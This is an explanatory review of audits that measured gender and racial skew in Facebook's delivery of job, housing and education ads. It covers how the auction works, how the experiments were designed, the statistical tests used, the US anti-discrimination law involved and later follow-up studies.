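# Audits of Skew in Facebook's Ad Delivery: Ali et al. (2019) and Imana et al. (2021)

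## How does Facebook decide who sees an ad, and what was known before 2019?

Facebook sells advertising space by automated auction. Whenever a space opens up as a user scrolls through the site, the company's software picks one ad for that user from all the ads that could fill it. Facebook, now called Meta, took in about $114.9 billion from advertising in 2021, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's complaint in a housing discrimination case, *United States of America v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2022). Some of these ads offer jobs, homes or loans, and US law prohibits certain kinds of discrimination in advertising them.

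Two studies tested whether Facebook's software itself distributes such ads unevenly by gender or race. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, bought ads on Facebook, including job and housing ads, and measured who received them. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, added a control for job qualifications and compared Facebook with LinkedIn. Both studies are black-box audits. The researchers could not see the platforms' code or internal data, so they varied the ads they bought and recorded the delivery statistics that any advertiser receives. They looked for demographic differences between the audiences reached that the advertiser's targeting does not explain. These differences are called skew, and they may or may not be unlawful.

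### Targeting and delivery

The advertiser, and then Facebook, decide who sees an ad. The advertiser supplies the headline, text and image (together, the ad creative), sets a budget, and chooses which users may see the ad. Choosing these users is called ad targeting, and the users who fit the choice form the eligible audience. Ali et al. report that by 2019 Facebook let advertisers target by over 1,000 ready-made attributes, along with age, gender and location. Advertisers could also target a custom audience, by uploading a list of specific people for Facebook to match to its accounts, or a lookalike audience of users who resemble the people on such a list.

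Facebook then decides which eligible users see the ad. This step is called ad delivery, and the users it reaches are the actual audience. A modest budget buys only a fraction of the possible views, so the actual audience can differ a good deal from the target audience. The advertiser influences delivery through its budget and its objective, which is the result it asks Facebook to maximise (views, clicks, or a later step such as a purchase or job application). Facebook told advertisers in its documentation at the time that it would show an ad to people in the target audience who were likely to produce that result. An employer that targets every adult in a city and chooses clicks as its objective is therefore asking Facebook to show the ad to the adults it expects to click.

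If women and men click on an ad at different rates, an objective of clicks can skew delivery by gender even if the advertiser never mentioned gender. Responsibility for this skew is hard to assign because the advertiser picks the objective and the platform carries it out. Imana and colleagues therefore treat the objective as a separate source of skew.

### One auction, step by step

When a space for an ad opens up, Facebook compares the ads whose eligible audience includes the user. Advertisers usually set a daily or lifetime budget, with an optional cap on each bid, and Facebook bids on their behalf. In the 2019 description that Ali and colleagues quote, the ad with the highest "total value" wins. Total value combines the bid, the estimated action rate, and the ad's quality and relevance, so the highest bidder does not always win.

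At the time, Facebook described the estimated action rate as how well an ad performs, which Ali and colleagues took to mean engagement among users in general. It described relevance as how interesting or useful a given user would find the ad. In 2022, the U.S. Department of Justice instead described the estimated action rate as how likely a particular user was to engage, and said the quality factor was also partly personalised. Under both descriptions, the total includes a prediction about the individual user.

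An invented example shows what such a prediction can do. Suppose that a warehouse advertises jobs and bids $1.00 per click, while a shoe shop bids $1.50. Suppose also that the platform multiplies each bid by the predicted click rate to get the value of one showing, and that the two ads are of equal quality. (Facebook's 2019 description gave no formula; the multiplication is a simplification.)

| User | Ad | Bid per click | Predicted click rate | Value of one showing |
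|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | Warehouse job | $1.00 | 3% | 3.00 cents |
| First user | Shoe shop | $1.50 | 1.5% | 2.25 cents |
| Second user | Warehouse job | $1.00 | 1% | 1.00 cent |
| Second user | Shoe shop | $1.50 | 1.5% | 2.25 cents |

The warehouse wins the auction for the first user despite its lower bid, and loses the auction for the second. Suppose the eligible audience contains 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the platform predicts a 3% click rate for 600 of the men and 300 of the women, and 1% for everyone else. If the warehouse competes with the shoe shop once for each user, its job ad reaches 600 men and 300 women, so two-thirds of the people who see it are men, compared with half of the eligible audience. The average predicted click rates are much closer together, at 2.2% for men and 1.6% for women. But only the winner of each auction shows its ad, so a moderate difference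 in prediction can become a large difference in delivery.

### Two suspected routes to skew

In that example, the skew comes from relevance prediction. Platforms record how users respond to ads and show later ads to people who resemble those who responded. If the record links a kind of job or picture with men, the software can favour men without being instructed to. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026), a recent study of government advertising on Google, lists differing engagement rates between groups as a cause separate from predicted relevance. Where groups really do engage at different rates, even a perfectly accurate model that optimises for engagement will produce skew. An auditor therefore cannot tell from uneven delivery alone whether the platform relied on a stereotype or on a real difference in behaviour.

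Competition among advertisers is the other suspected cause of skew. Some users are worth more to advertisers, and an advertiser with little money tends to lose the auctions for them. In the invented example, suppose Facebook now predicts a 2% click rate on the job ad for every user, so each showing is worth 2 cents. If rival ads worth 2.5 cents are competing for 600 of the women but only 300 of the men, the job ad reaches 400 women and 700 men, an audience about 64% male. If the warehouse raises its bid to $1.30, each showing is worth 2.6 cents and its ad wins every auction, so the audience is even again if the budget lasts. Because Facebook's predictions are the same for men and women here, the skew comes from other advertisers' demand, but Facebook designed the auction and places bids in it for its customers.

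In both cases, an outside observer sees the same thing, a job ad that mostly men received. More ordinary causes can produce the same result, such as more men being online while the ad ran. An audit that aims to identify the platform's own contribution has to hold the other causes constant.

### What has changed since the audits

The auction's basic design is the same, although much of the system around it is new. Instagram, which Meta also owns, still tells users in its help pages that the ad with the highest total value wins, and that this is not always the ad with the highest bid. It says total value is calculated from the advertiser's bid, the estimated action rate and ad quality.

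As a result of a 2022 settlement with the Justice Department, Meta introduced the Variance Reduction System (VRS) in January 2023, after both audits had run (Meta, 2023). It was first used for housing ads in the United States, and Corpus and Koenecke describe it as now covering job and credit ads too. The VRS compares an ad's actual audience with its eligible audience by sex and estimated race, then changes a multiplier in the auction to bring the two closer. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, by Meta engineers Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), gives a simplified formula for the auction. The total bid is the sum of an advertiser bid, meaning what one showing is worth to the advertiser, and a quality bid that reflects the user's experience. The VRS acts on the advertiser bid.

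Meta now makes more use of personal prediction in retrieval, the stage before any auction that cuts tens of millions of candidate ads down to a few thousand. Meta (2024) reported that its older retrieval systems could personalise this step only to a limited degree, and that a new one, Andromeda, does so with a large neural network. An ad that retrieval drops for a given user never reaches the auction, where the VRS could have raised its bid. Advertisers also leave more of the targeting to Meta, whose Advantage+ tools can choose the audience for them, although Meta still limits the audience categories available for housing, job and credit ads. Instagram has used a far larger ranking model since late 2025, and Meta (2026) credits it with a 5% rise in click-through rate among the users it covers. The 2019 and 2021 audits measured a system that Meta has since largely rebuilt, so their figures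 do not describe the present one.

### The evidence before 2019

The best-known early finding concerned targeting. Ali and colleagues recount that in 2016 reporters at the news organisation ProPublica placed housing ads on Facebook that excluded users by "ethnic affinity", a label Facebook assigned them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the categories that housing advertisers could exclude that October included "African American (US)" and "Asian American (US)". Facebook said the next month that it would disable the feature for housing ads, but a year later it was still approving rental ads with such exclusions, under the new name "multicultural affinity". The company maintained that the label tracked users' interest in a culture, not their race. The episode showed how an advertiser could use Facebook's tools to discriminate, but not what would happen to an ad whose advertiser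 excluded nobody.

Two studies of Google addressed that question more directly. Latanya Sweeney found in 2013 that searches for names given mainly to Black babies were more likely to bring up ads suggesting an arrest record than searches for names given mainly to white babies. Datta and colleagues found that Google accounts marked as female received fewer ads related to high-paying jobs than accounts marked as male. Both groups of researchers could see only which ads appeared. As Imana and colleagues point out, neither method could separate the effect of the platform's algorithm from other possible causes, such as competition between advertisers and user activity. For example, the researchers' accounts would have received much the same ads if an advertiser had aimed its job ads at men, or if rivals had outbid it to reach women.

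Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker removed one of those uncertainties by running their own ads. The ads promoted careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, with targeting intended to be gender-neutral, but Facebook showed them to more men than women. Click prediction alone does not readily explain this, because women outnumbered men on Facebook and the women who saw the ads clicked on them at a higher rate. Lambrecht and Tucker argued that women cost more to reach because their readiness to click makes them more valuable to advertisers in general, so the ads lost more of the auctions to reach women.

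That account fits the competition route, but it remained a hypothesis about what caused the observed pattern. Testing it meant varying only how much the advertiser was willing to spend, as Ali and colleagues later did. The observed pattern also could not show whether relevance prediction adds a skew of its own. Testing that requires ads that differ only in content and run at the same time, to the same audience and on the same budget, so that rival bids and users' online habits affect them alike.

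### The law, and the settlement of March 2019

Two federal statutes matter most for these audits. The Fair Housing Act prohibits discrimination in housing and housing advertising based on race, colour, religion, sex, disability, familial status or national origin. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment, prohibits job advertising that discriminates by characteristics such as race or sex. Imana and colleagues interpret Title VII as applying to the outcomes of ad delivery as well as to advertisers' conduct, but they acknowledge that its application to ad platforms is unclear.

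A plaintiff can argue discrimination in two ways. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, as when a landlord excludes women from an ad's eligible audience. Disparate impact means that a practice neutral on its face disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification. An auction that ranks ads by predicted clicks could count as disparate impact even if nobody at the company considered race. The two sides would then mainly dispute the justification, because a platform has an obvious business reason to predict clicks. The U.S. Department of Justice anticipated this defense in 2022, alleging that Facebook could serve its business interests through less discriminatory means.

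Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act complicates any such claim. It shields online platforms from liability for content that others supply, and an advertiser supplies the ad. A legal analysis by Datta and co-authors, which Imana and colleagues summarise, argued that this protection may apply where skew follows from an advertiser's own choices but may not where it results wholly from the platform's algorithms. If so, liability could depend on separating the platform's part in the skew from everyone else's, which the earlier studies had been unable to do.

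Several civil rights organisations, led by the National Fair Housing Alliance, sued Facebook in March 2018 and settled a year later. Facebook agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, gender or ZIP code, and to block other attributes "describing or appearing to relate to protected classes". It also agreed to rebuild its lookalike tool for those ads so that the tool would no longer use sex, age or religious views, among other things.

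The settlement did not require any change to ad delivery, as the U.S. Department of Justice later noted. It arguably made delivery matter more, because the new limits pushed housing, job and credit advertisers toward broad targeting. Facebook told advertisers in its guidance that targeting broadly means relying mostly on its delivery system to find the best people for an ad. That same month, the federal housing department charged the company over delivery as well as targeting. The company replied that the agency had "no evidence" that Facebook's delivery systems played a part in discrimination.

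## What did the 2019 study show about Facebook's own part in the skew?

Ali and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads, which were shown millions of times. In each experiment, they ran several ads at once, targeted the same audience, and varied only one feature, such as the daily budget or the image, so any difference in who saw the ads had to come from that feature. They began with subjects such as cosmetics, where uneven delivery has little legal significance, before moving to jobs and housing.

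### Measuring gender and race

Facebook tells advertisers how many men and women an ad has reached, and the researchers collected these counts every two minutes. For many of the gender experiments, they built audiences from 20 lists of randomly generated phone numbers, each with a million valid North American numbers. Facebook matched about 220,000 users to each list. The researchers repeated some experiments targeting all adult US users to check that the results did not depend on these lists.

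Measuring race took more work because Facebook does not report the race of the people an ad reaches. It does report their location by media market (a group of counties that receive similar television and radio stations). North Carolina publishes its voter records, which include each voter's name, address and self-reported race. The researchers used these records to create custom audiences in which all the white voters lived in one set of markets and all the Black voters in another. If Facebook reported that an ad had reached someone in Raleigh, they could infer that person's race.

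| Audience | Wilmington and Raleigh–Durham | Charlotte, Greensboro and two Greenville markets |
|---|---|---|
| A | 400,000 white voters | 400,000 Black voters |
| B | 400,000 Black voters | 400,000 white voters |
| C | 900,002 white voters | 892,097 Black voters |

In audience C, white and Black voters always live in different places, so a local difference can look like a racial one. Running an ad to both A and B corrects for this because B reverses where the two groups live. Suppose an ad appeals twice as much to people around Raleigh as to people around Charlotte, whatever their race. In audience A, with white users around Raleigh and Black users around Charlotte, it might reach 200 white and 100 Black users, which looks like a racial skew. In audience B, it would reach 100 white and 200 Black users. Together, the two runs reach 300 of each, so the false skew disappears. The researchers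 used both arrangements for their housing ads but ran their job ads only to audience C, so the racial figures for the job ads may partly reflect geography.

About 10% of delivery fell outside the chosen markets, perhaps because some voters had moved or were travelling, and the researchers excluded it. The first version of the paper, published on 3 April 2019, wrongly put this share at 40–50%. Ali and colleagues corrected the figure in the next version and, at Facebook's request, relabelled their charts to show an "estimated" fraction of white users. After a reader pointed out errors, they later changed how they calculated confidence intervals and reported that this affected none of their conclusions.

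To decide whether two ads had reached different audiences, they used a standard test for comparing two proportions:

Z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of men (or of white users) in the two audiences, n₁ and n₂ are their sizes, and p is the share in both combined. The researchers called a difference significant if Z was at least 2.576, the threshold for 99% confidence. A gap between 43% and 39% men is significant only if each ad reaches at least about 2,000 people. The test assumes that each person reached is an independent draw, which may not hold for a delivery system that adjusts while the ads run. Repeated runs are therefore better evidence than a high Z from a single pair of ads.

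### What a bigger budget changes

The first experiment tested Lambrecht and Tucker's suggestion that women cost more to reach. The researchers ran the same ad with daily budgets of $1, $2, $5, $10, $20 and $50, several times at each level. Men made up over 55% of the audience at very low budgets and under 45% at high ones. The correlation between budget and the share of men was −0.88 when the ad targeted all US users and −0.73 when it targeted the phone-number audiences.

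The ad and its targeting never changed, so this result shows that competition for users can skew delivery independently of the ad's content. An employer with a small budget may reach fewer women for that reason alone. The experiment does not show why women cost more to reach, so Lambrecht and Tucker's explanation remains a hypothesis. In the later experiments, every ad in a group had the same budget, usually $20 a day, so budget could not explain the differences in their delivery.

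### From the picture to the prediction

To test the effect of content, the researchers made one ad for bodybuilding and one for cosmetics, and targeted both at adults of any gender. The bodybuilding ad's audience was over 75% male on average, while the cosmetics ad's was over 90% female.

The researchers then rebuilt both ads piece by piece, starting with only a web link and a blank picture. At that stage, men made up 48% of the bodybuilding ad's audience and 40% of the cosmetics ad's. Adding the text or the headline made little difference, but adding the image changed the shares to 91% and 5%. Other parts of the ads also had an influence. When the researchers ran each ad with the other's image, the skew shrank, and the bodybuilding image with cosmetics text came closest to an even split.

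These results show that an ad's content matters, but not how. The skew was present from the start of each run, which counts against the explanation that Facebook shows a new ad widely at first and then directs it to the kinds of people who click on it. The researchers also swapped the images of two running ads after about six and a half hours. Within an hour the gender proportions of the ads' audiences had reversed, although men's and women's click rates had not changed significantly. Clicks are rare, so a few hours of data could miss a modest change in behaviour.

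A further experiment avoided that weakness by making the images invisible to people. The researchers picked five images with stereotypically masculine appeal and five with feminine appeal, and made a 98% transparent copy of each. The copies look like white squares, but their files still contain the image data. The researchers confirmed that the images were invisible by sending the ads to themselves. They ran all 20 images and five blank ones with the same headline, text and link. In the phone-number audiences, about 43% of the people reached by the masculine images were men, compared with 39% for the feminine images. The gap was wider among all US users, at 58% against 44%. The invisible copies had much the same gender split as the visible originals.

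Viewers could not see the pictures, so they could not have reacted to them, and the difference must have arisen in Facebook's own systems. Ali and colleagues infer that Facebook classifies images automatically and uses the result to steer ads toward different users. They do not know how the classifier works, and say it may pick up traces in the nearly white displayed image. Those traces would be too faint for a person to notice, so the response would still come from software.

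The researchers used the reach objective in this experiment because, when the objective was traffic, Facebook restored some contrast to the transparent images and made them visible again. Delivery was uneven even though an advertiser that chooses reach is asking for views rather than clicks.

This experiment is the study's strongest evidence about Facebook's own part in the skew, but it does not show that Facebook's predictions were wrong. The company's software may have learned from how men and women responded to similar pictures in earlier ads. The experiment shows only that skew can arise before people respond to the new ad.

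### Jobs and homes

The job ads covered eleven occupations: doctors, nurses, lawyers, preschool teachers, AI developers, secretaries, janitors, taxi drivers, lumberjacks, supermarket clerks and restaurant cashiers. Each ad linked to real listings and ran with five stock photos, showing a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman, or no people. The ads ran for 24 hours with clicks as the objective. The housing ads offered cheap or luxury homes, to rent or to buy, and ran for 12 hours beside a generic ad that linked to Google. The researchers also advertised lists of the year's best albums, expecting tastes to differ by race.

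| Ad | Voter audience | Make-up of the audience reached |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30 albums | C only | 45% white |
| Country albums | C only | 80% white |
| Hip-hop albums | C only | 13% white |
| Lumber industry jobs | C only | 90% men, 72% white |
| Supermarket cashier jobs | C only | 85% women |
| Janitor jobs | C only | Over 65% women, over 75% Black |
| Taxi company jobs | C only | 75% Black |
| Cheap houses to buy | A and B | 49% white |
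| Luxury homes to rent | A and B | 27% white |

The gender differences between the job ads are large, and Facebook reports gender directly, so geography is not a concern for them. The eleven occupations make 55 possible pairs, and testing that many makes false positives more likely, so the researchers applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Even at the stricter threshold of about 0.0002, most pairs differed significantly.

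Ali and colleagues speak of skew only where ads that ran at the same time to the same people reached different mixes. An audience far from 50:50 by race is not evidence of skew on its own. The voter audiences were split roughly evenly by race, but white and Black voters may differ in how many of them use Facebook and in when they are online. The generic ad also reached a mostly Black audience. For the taxi ads, the relevant comparison is with the lumber ads, whose audience had almost three times the share of white users. Among the housing ads, the luxury rentals reached a racial mix close to the generic ad's, while the cheap houses for sale reached a clearly different one. The housing ads showed little skew by gender.

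The Intercept's early coverage quoted the first version of the paper, in which some housing ads reached audiences over 85% white and others over 65% Black. The researchers had not yet flipped the voter audiences in that version. In the later version, which used flipped audiences, the gap between the extremes fell from about 50 percentage points to 22. Geography may not account for the whole drop, because the researchers also removed ad variants that showed a Black or a white family. Still, the drop is a good reason to treat the racial figures for the job ads as rough estimates.

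### How far the results reach

The researchers measured only their own ads, so they could not say how Facebook delivers lumber ads in general. They argued, though, that skew this large in a small set of ads makes similar results likely for real employers. They also could not say which property of an ad caused the skew. The photos differed between occupations as well as within them, and the earlier experiments had shown that a picture can strongly affect delivery. An employer that used a company logo might reach a different audience for the same job.

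The researchers set all the job and housing ads to optimise for clicks. The invisible-image experiment suggests that another objective would not guarantee even delivery, but it does not show how large the skew in job ads would then be. The gender analysis covers only users whom Facebook reported as male or female, and the racial analysis covers only white and Black voters in one state. The researchers also did not test whether men and women differed in their qualifications for the jobs, a question that Imana and colleagues took up in 2021.

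Ali and colleagues called the skew in job and housing ads potentially discriminatory in a legal sense. They thought the uneven delivery of cosmetics ads might reinforce stereotypes but was unlikely to raise legal issues, and they did not argue that all skew is wrong.

### Facebook's response and later tests

The paper appeared days after Facebook said there was "no evidence" against its delivery systems. In its statement to The Intercept, the company did not dispute the findings. A spokesperson called Facebook's recent changes to ad targeting "only a first step" and said the company had been looking at its delivery system with academics and civil rights experts and was "exploring more changes".

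A later test found a similar gender skew outside the United States. In 2020 the Berlin-based nonprofit AlgorithmWatch advertised six kinds of job in Germany, Poland, France, Spain and Switzerland, targeting the ads only by location. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated discrimination* reports that in Germany an ad for truck drivers reached 4,864 men and 386 women, while a child care ad running at the same time reached 6,456 women and 258 men. Journalismfund.eu, which funded the project, says the pattern for these two jobs was similar in every country. In France the team varied the wording and picture of a truck-driving ad, in one case replacing the truck with cosmetics, and found that Facebook relied mostly on the picture.

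AlgorithmWatch also tested Google, where the differences were smaller and followed no consistent pattern. In Germany, the ad Google showed most to women was the one for truck driving. But the two platforms are hard to compare because Google required the team to set its own bid for each click. The European test did not measure race. Facebook also cut parts of it short, suspending all the ads in Spain after a few hours as a supposed "get rich quick scheme" and two of the ads in Poland as political.

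In both of these experiments, the investigators placed the ads themselves. In *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook*, Ali, Goetzen and colleagues (2023) studied ads from ordinary advertisers instead. They recruited 132 active Facebook users in the United States, whose browsers recorded the ads they saw over three months, along with Facebook's information about each advertiser's targeting. The team classified 32,587 of the ads by hand and labelled some as problematic, including scams, clickbait, and ads for sensitive products such as loans or gambling.

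About a fifth of the ads used Facebook's default targeting, which makes every adult in the country eligible to see them. Skew persisted among these ads. The share of problematic ads was 7.7 percentage points higher for participants born before 1980 than for younger ones, and 5.9 points lower for women than for other participants. The share of deceptive ads was 2.8 points higher for Hispanic participants. Black participants saw more clickbait than white participants across all ads, but the difference was not significant among ads with default targeting, which suggests that advertisers' own choices were responsible for the gap.

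Ali, Goetzen and colleagues attribute the skew in default-targeted ads purely to the platform's optimisation. Their design does not support so strong a claim, because they did not know the advertisers' budgets, and the 2019 experiment had shown that budget alone can change who sees an ad. The panel recorded only desktop browsing, and just 16 of its active members were Hispanic. The study's main contribution is to show that ordinary ads are also delivered unevenly without targeting, which the 2019 researchers could only infer from their own ads.

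Newer audits have examined other kinds of ads, as in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024), and Meta's attempts to reduce skew, as in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025). *Race Discrimination in Internet Advertising* (2024), a field experiment on skin tone in ads, is more relevant to how much of the skew comes from users and how much from the platform. Its researchers ran 1,200 ads at once, and Meta warned them that it could not optimise the audience for so many. The effect of skin tone persisted anyway, which suggests bias among users themselves, although the researchers caution that other optimisation tools may still have been running. If users do respond differently by race, software that learns from their clicks can reproduce that bias when it selects who sees later ads.

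## Could differences in qualifications explain the skew in job ads?

Facebook could have responded to the 2019 findings by arguing that its software might send job ads to the people qualified for them. If more men than women on the site have forestry experience, an ad for lumber jobs that reaches mostly men may only reflect that difference. Ali and colleagues could not rule this out, because their ads covered occupations that call for different skills. Imana and colleagues expected platforms to raise this defence and designed their 2021 audit to test it.

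### Similar jobs, different workforces

Imana and colleagues compared ads from employers hiring for similar work. As in the 2019 experiments, they ran the ads in pairs with the same timing, audience and budget. The ads in each pair linked to real openings with similar requirements, but the share of women differed greatly between the two companies or their industries.

| Job | Employer expected to have fewer women | Employer expected to have more women |
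|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (2% of drivers) | Instacart (over 50% of drivers) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all employees, perhaps 14% of technical staff) | Netflix (35% of technical staff) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (17.9% of sales staff at car dealerships) | Reeds Jewelers (62% of sales staff in jewellery stores) |

These figures vary in quality. The figures for sales staff are averages for each industry, and the Domino's figure comes from a 2018 pay-gap report on British stores, although the ads were for jobs in North Carolina. But the researchers used the figures only to choose the pairs and to predict which ad would reach more women, so an error in them could not create a difference in delivery.

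The researchers define three groups of users. A is everyone the ad targets, Q is the part of A that the platform considers qualified for the job, and O is the part of Q that is online while the ad runs. Both ads have the same A because they target the same audience, the same Q because the jobs have similar requirements, and the same O because the ads run together. If the platform chose viewers from O without regard to gender, women would make up about the same share of each ad's viewers, even if that share wasn't half. A gap between the two ads therefore suggests that something in the platform's algorithm other than qualifications caused it.

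The assumption that the paired jobs require similar qualifications is the hardest to verify, because the researchers judged the similarity from outside the companies. Two software engineering jobs can require different specialisms, and selling cars may require different product knowledge than selling jewellery. The delivery jobs are the safest comparison because they require little training.

The team ran the ads in February 2021, spending $50 on each. To avoid influencing delivery, they wrote gender-neutral text and used company logos or pictures of offices. They ran every pair three times on each platform, generally with a fresh audience of North Carolina voters so that data from an earlier run could not affect delivery.

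### Facebook, with two different objectives

The first ads used the conversion objective, under which the platform looks for people likely to take an action such as submitting an application. Facebook's delivery was significantly skewed toward the makeup of the existing workforces in all nine trials. Instacart's ad reached a larger share of women than Domino's, Netflix's a larger share than Nvidia's, and Reeds's a larger share than Leith's. Differences in qualifications cannot easily explain this pattern. Aleksandra Korolova said in MIT Technology Review's *Facebook’s ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (2021) that Facebook reproduces such skews "even though there's no qualification justification". The researchers could not say why the skew arose, because Facebook does not disclose how its system works.

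Facebook could argue that it was only following instructions, because an employer that chooses the conversions objective has asked for likely applicants. The team therefore reran the Facebook ads with the reach objective, which asks for as many views as possible. The gap between the ads narrowed for all three jobs but remained significant in seven of the nine trials. The exceptions were one driver trial and one sales trial.

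Imana and colleagues conclude that Facebook is responsible for the skew that remains under the reach objective, because the advertiser had asked only for views. It is harder to say who is responsible for the extra skew under the conversions objective, although Facebook knew the ad was for a job because the advertiser had declared it. The size of the extra skew is uncertain, because the researchers ran the two objectives at different times and on different audiences, making this comparison less controlled than the one between the ads in a pair.

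### How much the LinkedIn result shows

LinkedIn's delivery showed no significant skew in eight of nine trials, all with the conversion objective. Gender was harder to measure on LinkedIn, which reports viewers' counties to advertisers but not their gender. The researchers therefore adapted the 2019 method for inferring race. They drew male voters from half of North Carolina's counties and female voters from the other half, and reversed the halves for some trials.

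One trial of the driver ads shows how much such a result can reveal. Leaving out views with no reported county, the paper gives these counts:

| Ad | Women | Men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instacart | 232 | 194 | 54.5% |
| Domino's | 233 | 241 | 49.2% |

The gap is 5.3 percentage points, in the direction the researchers had predicted. To decide whether chance could explain it, they used the same test of two proportions as Ali and colleagues. Women make up 465 of the 900 views in the two ads combined, or 51.7%, so the calculation is:

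Z = (0.545 − 0.492) / √[0.517 × 0.483 × (1/426 + 1/474)] ≈ 0.053 / 0.0334 ≈ 1.59

The researchers recorded no skew because Z did not exceed 1.96, the threshold for 95% confidence. In a trial of this size, the observed gap had to be at least about 6.5 points to pass that threshold, and chance variation would have hidden a true gap of 6.5 points about half the time. The counts are compatible with a true gap from about 1 point in Domino's favour to about 12 points in Instacart's, so they are weak evidence that LinkedIn's delivery was even.

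The predicted skew did not appear in the other two pairs shown to this audience. Women made up 53.1% of the views for Netflix and 52.7% for Nvidia. For the sales jobs, the difference was the opposite of what was predicted, with 46.4% women for the jeweller and 52.5% for the car dealer.

Missing data adds to the uncertainty. LinkedIn withholds a county's count when two or fewer people there saw the ad, so the researchers could not infer gender for between 31% and 43.7% of the views of these six ads. They argue that the missing data matters little if gender is spread evenly across counties. But the missing views all come from counties where few people saw the ad, so they are not a random sample.

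The one significant LinkedIn trial, for the sales jobs, is hard to interpret. The paper says the skew ran opposite to what the researchers expected, but then says the Reeds ad reached more women, which is what they expected. The result also only just passed the threshold for significance. Even on a platform with no skew, nine independent trials would produce at least one significant result about 37% of the time.

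Facebook's results were much clearer, with Z scores of 11 or more in the sales trials, compared with 1.54 to 2.15 for LinkedIn. Some of the difference may come from how gender was measured, since Facebook reported it directly. The audit gives good evidence of skew on Facebook, but it does not show that LinkedIn had none.

### What the law means by a qualification

Imana and colleagues connect their test to Title VII's term "bona fide occupational qualification", which they describe as a requirement necessary to carry out a job. The statutory meaning is narrower. An employer may prefer people of a particular sex, religion or national origin only where that characteristic is reasonably necessary to the business, as when a theatre casts a woman in a female role. A driving licence or a computer science degree is not a qualification of this kind, and Domino's would have little basis for arguing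 that its drivers must be men. The exception does not cover race, so it could not justify the racial skew in the 2019 job ads.

Ordinary qualifications matter instead in disparate-impact cases, where an employer can defend a practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. A platform might try a similar argument if its delivery system really did select for relevant skills. The 2021 audit is useful against that defence, even though the paper connects it to the wrong legal exception.

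Imana and colleagues call an algorithm discriminatory if it produces a skew that qualifications do not explain. That definition is workable for an experiment, but a court would also have to decide whether the statute covers an ad platform, whether the platform has some other justification, and how much responsibility the advertiser bears. The researchers are more careful about the legal question, writing that Facebook's algorithms "may be responsible for unlawful discriminatory outcomes".

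### Interest, and the comparison with newspapers

Two jobs can have the same requirements and still attract different people. Perhaps more women than men want to sell jewellery, and the reverse is true for cars. The paired ads hold qualifications constant but not interest, so accurate predictions of interest could account for the skew that the 2021 audit found. Imana and colleagues argue that a factor unrelated to qualifications may be unlawful in job advertising even if it increases engagement.

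The reach results support them to some extent. An employer that asks for as many views as possible has not asked the platform to predict who is interested, yet most trials with that goal were skewed too. Past behaviour is also an imperfect guide to interest. A woman who has never seen an ad for a job at a car dealership cannot have clicked on one, so a system that learns from clicks may mistake a lack of opportunity for a lack of interest. Even an accurate prediction about women in general can keep an ad from a woman who would have applied. But the audit did not measure who would have wanted each job, so it cannot show how much of the skew came from real differences in interest.

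Advertisers relied on such differences long before Facebook existed. An employer that recruits through a motoring magazine can expect to reach mostly men, and few people would blame the magazine. Ali and colleagues reply that online delivery differs from traditional media in three ways.

First, advertisers have less control over who sees their ads on Facebook. An employer can be confident of reaching a broad audience by buying space in a newspaper or programme that has one, but targeting everyone on Facebook gives no such assurance. Second, users have less control over which ads they see. Anyone can pick up a magazine aimed at other people, but Facebook users have no simple way to find the ads that the system has withheld from them. They can delete some of the interests that Facebook has inferred about them, but they cannot remove a negative inference, such as that they would not want to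 work in a lumber yard. They could change the gender on their profile, but that information is public. Third, journalists and members of the public can see which ads a newspaper prints, but the delivery of most online ads is hidden from them.

The first difference matters most for the job ads because it undermines the idea that the platform merely carries out the advertiser's choice. The reach trials strengthen this point, since even an employer that asked only for views could not count on an even audience. The other two explain why skew is hard to notice or avoid online, but they do not settle whether it is wrong to show job ads to the people most likely to be interested in them.

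### From jobs to colleges

In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, the same three researchers adapted the method to race. They paired for-profit colleges, where Black students made up 25% of enrolment nationally in 2022, with public colleges, where the figure was 14%. Some for-profit colleges have been accused of aiming recruitment at racial minorities, and studies have linked the sector to higher loan defaults and lower earnings. The researchers wanted to know whether Meta's system would reproduce the pattern for an advertiser that targeted Black and white users equally.

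The researchers chose colleges that were not very selective and offered part-time degrees online, so that neither grades nor distance should matter much. The ads ran between April 2023 and April 2024 to audiences of 15,000 Black and 15,000 white voters in North Carolina. As in the 2019 housing experiments, the researchers inferred race from location and ran each pair of ads twice, swapping the two groups' locations the second time. They began with neutral ads that showed a campus or logo and no people.

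| For-profit college (Black students) | Public college (Black students) | Neutral runs with significant skew |
|---|---|---|
| Strayer (79%) | Colorado State (7%) | 2 of 2 |
| American InterContinental (29%) | Fort Hays State (2%) | 1 of 2 |
| Monroe (42%) | Arizona State (7%) | 2 of 2 |

In all six runs, the for-profit college's ad reached a larger share of Black users, and the difference remained significant in five of them after a correction for multiple tests. The skew grew with ads modelled on the colleges' own, most of which showed Black faces for the for-profit colleges and white faces for the public ones. With these realistic ads, all three pairs were significantly skewed. The gap was 11 percentage points in one Strayer run with the realistic ads, compared with 7 in a run with neutral ads.

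The team also tested three private universities that had come under legal scrutiny for their marketing or recruitment. The audience for DeVry's ad was 52% Black, compared with 44% for Colorado State's. The gaps for Grand Canyon and Keiser were in the same direction, and two of the three gaps were significant.

The comparison has to be between paired ads because location can change an ad's audience but should affect both ads in a pair in much the same way. In an additional experiment, the researchers used whole states instead of local markets to infer race. One for-profit ad's audience was 52% Black when the Black voters came from Florida and 70% Black when the states were reversed.

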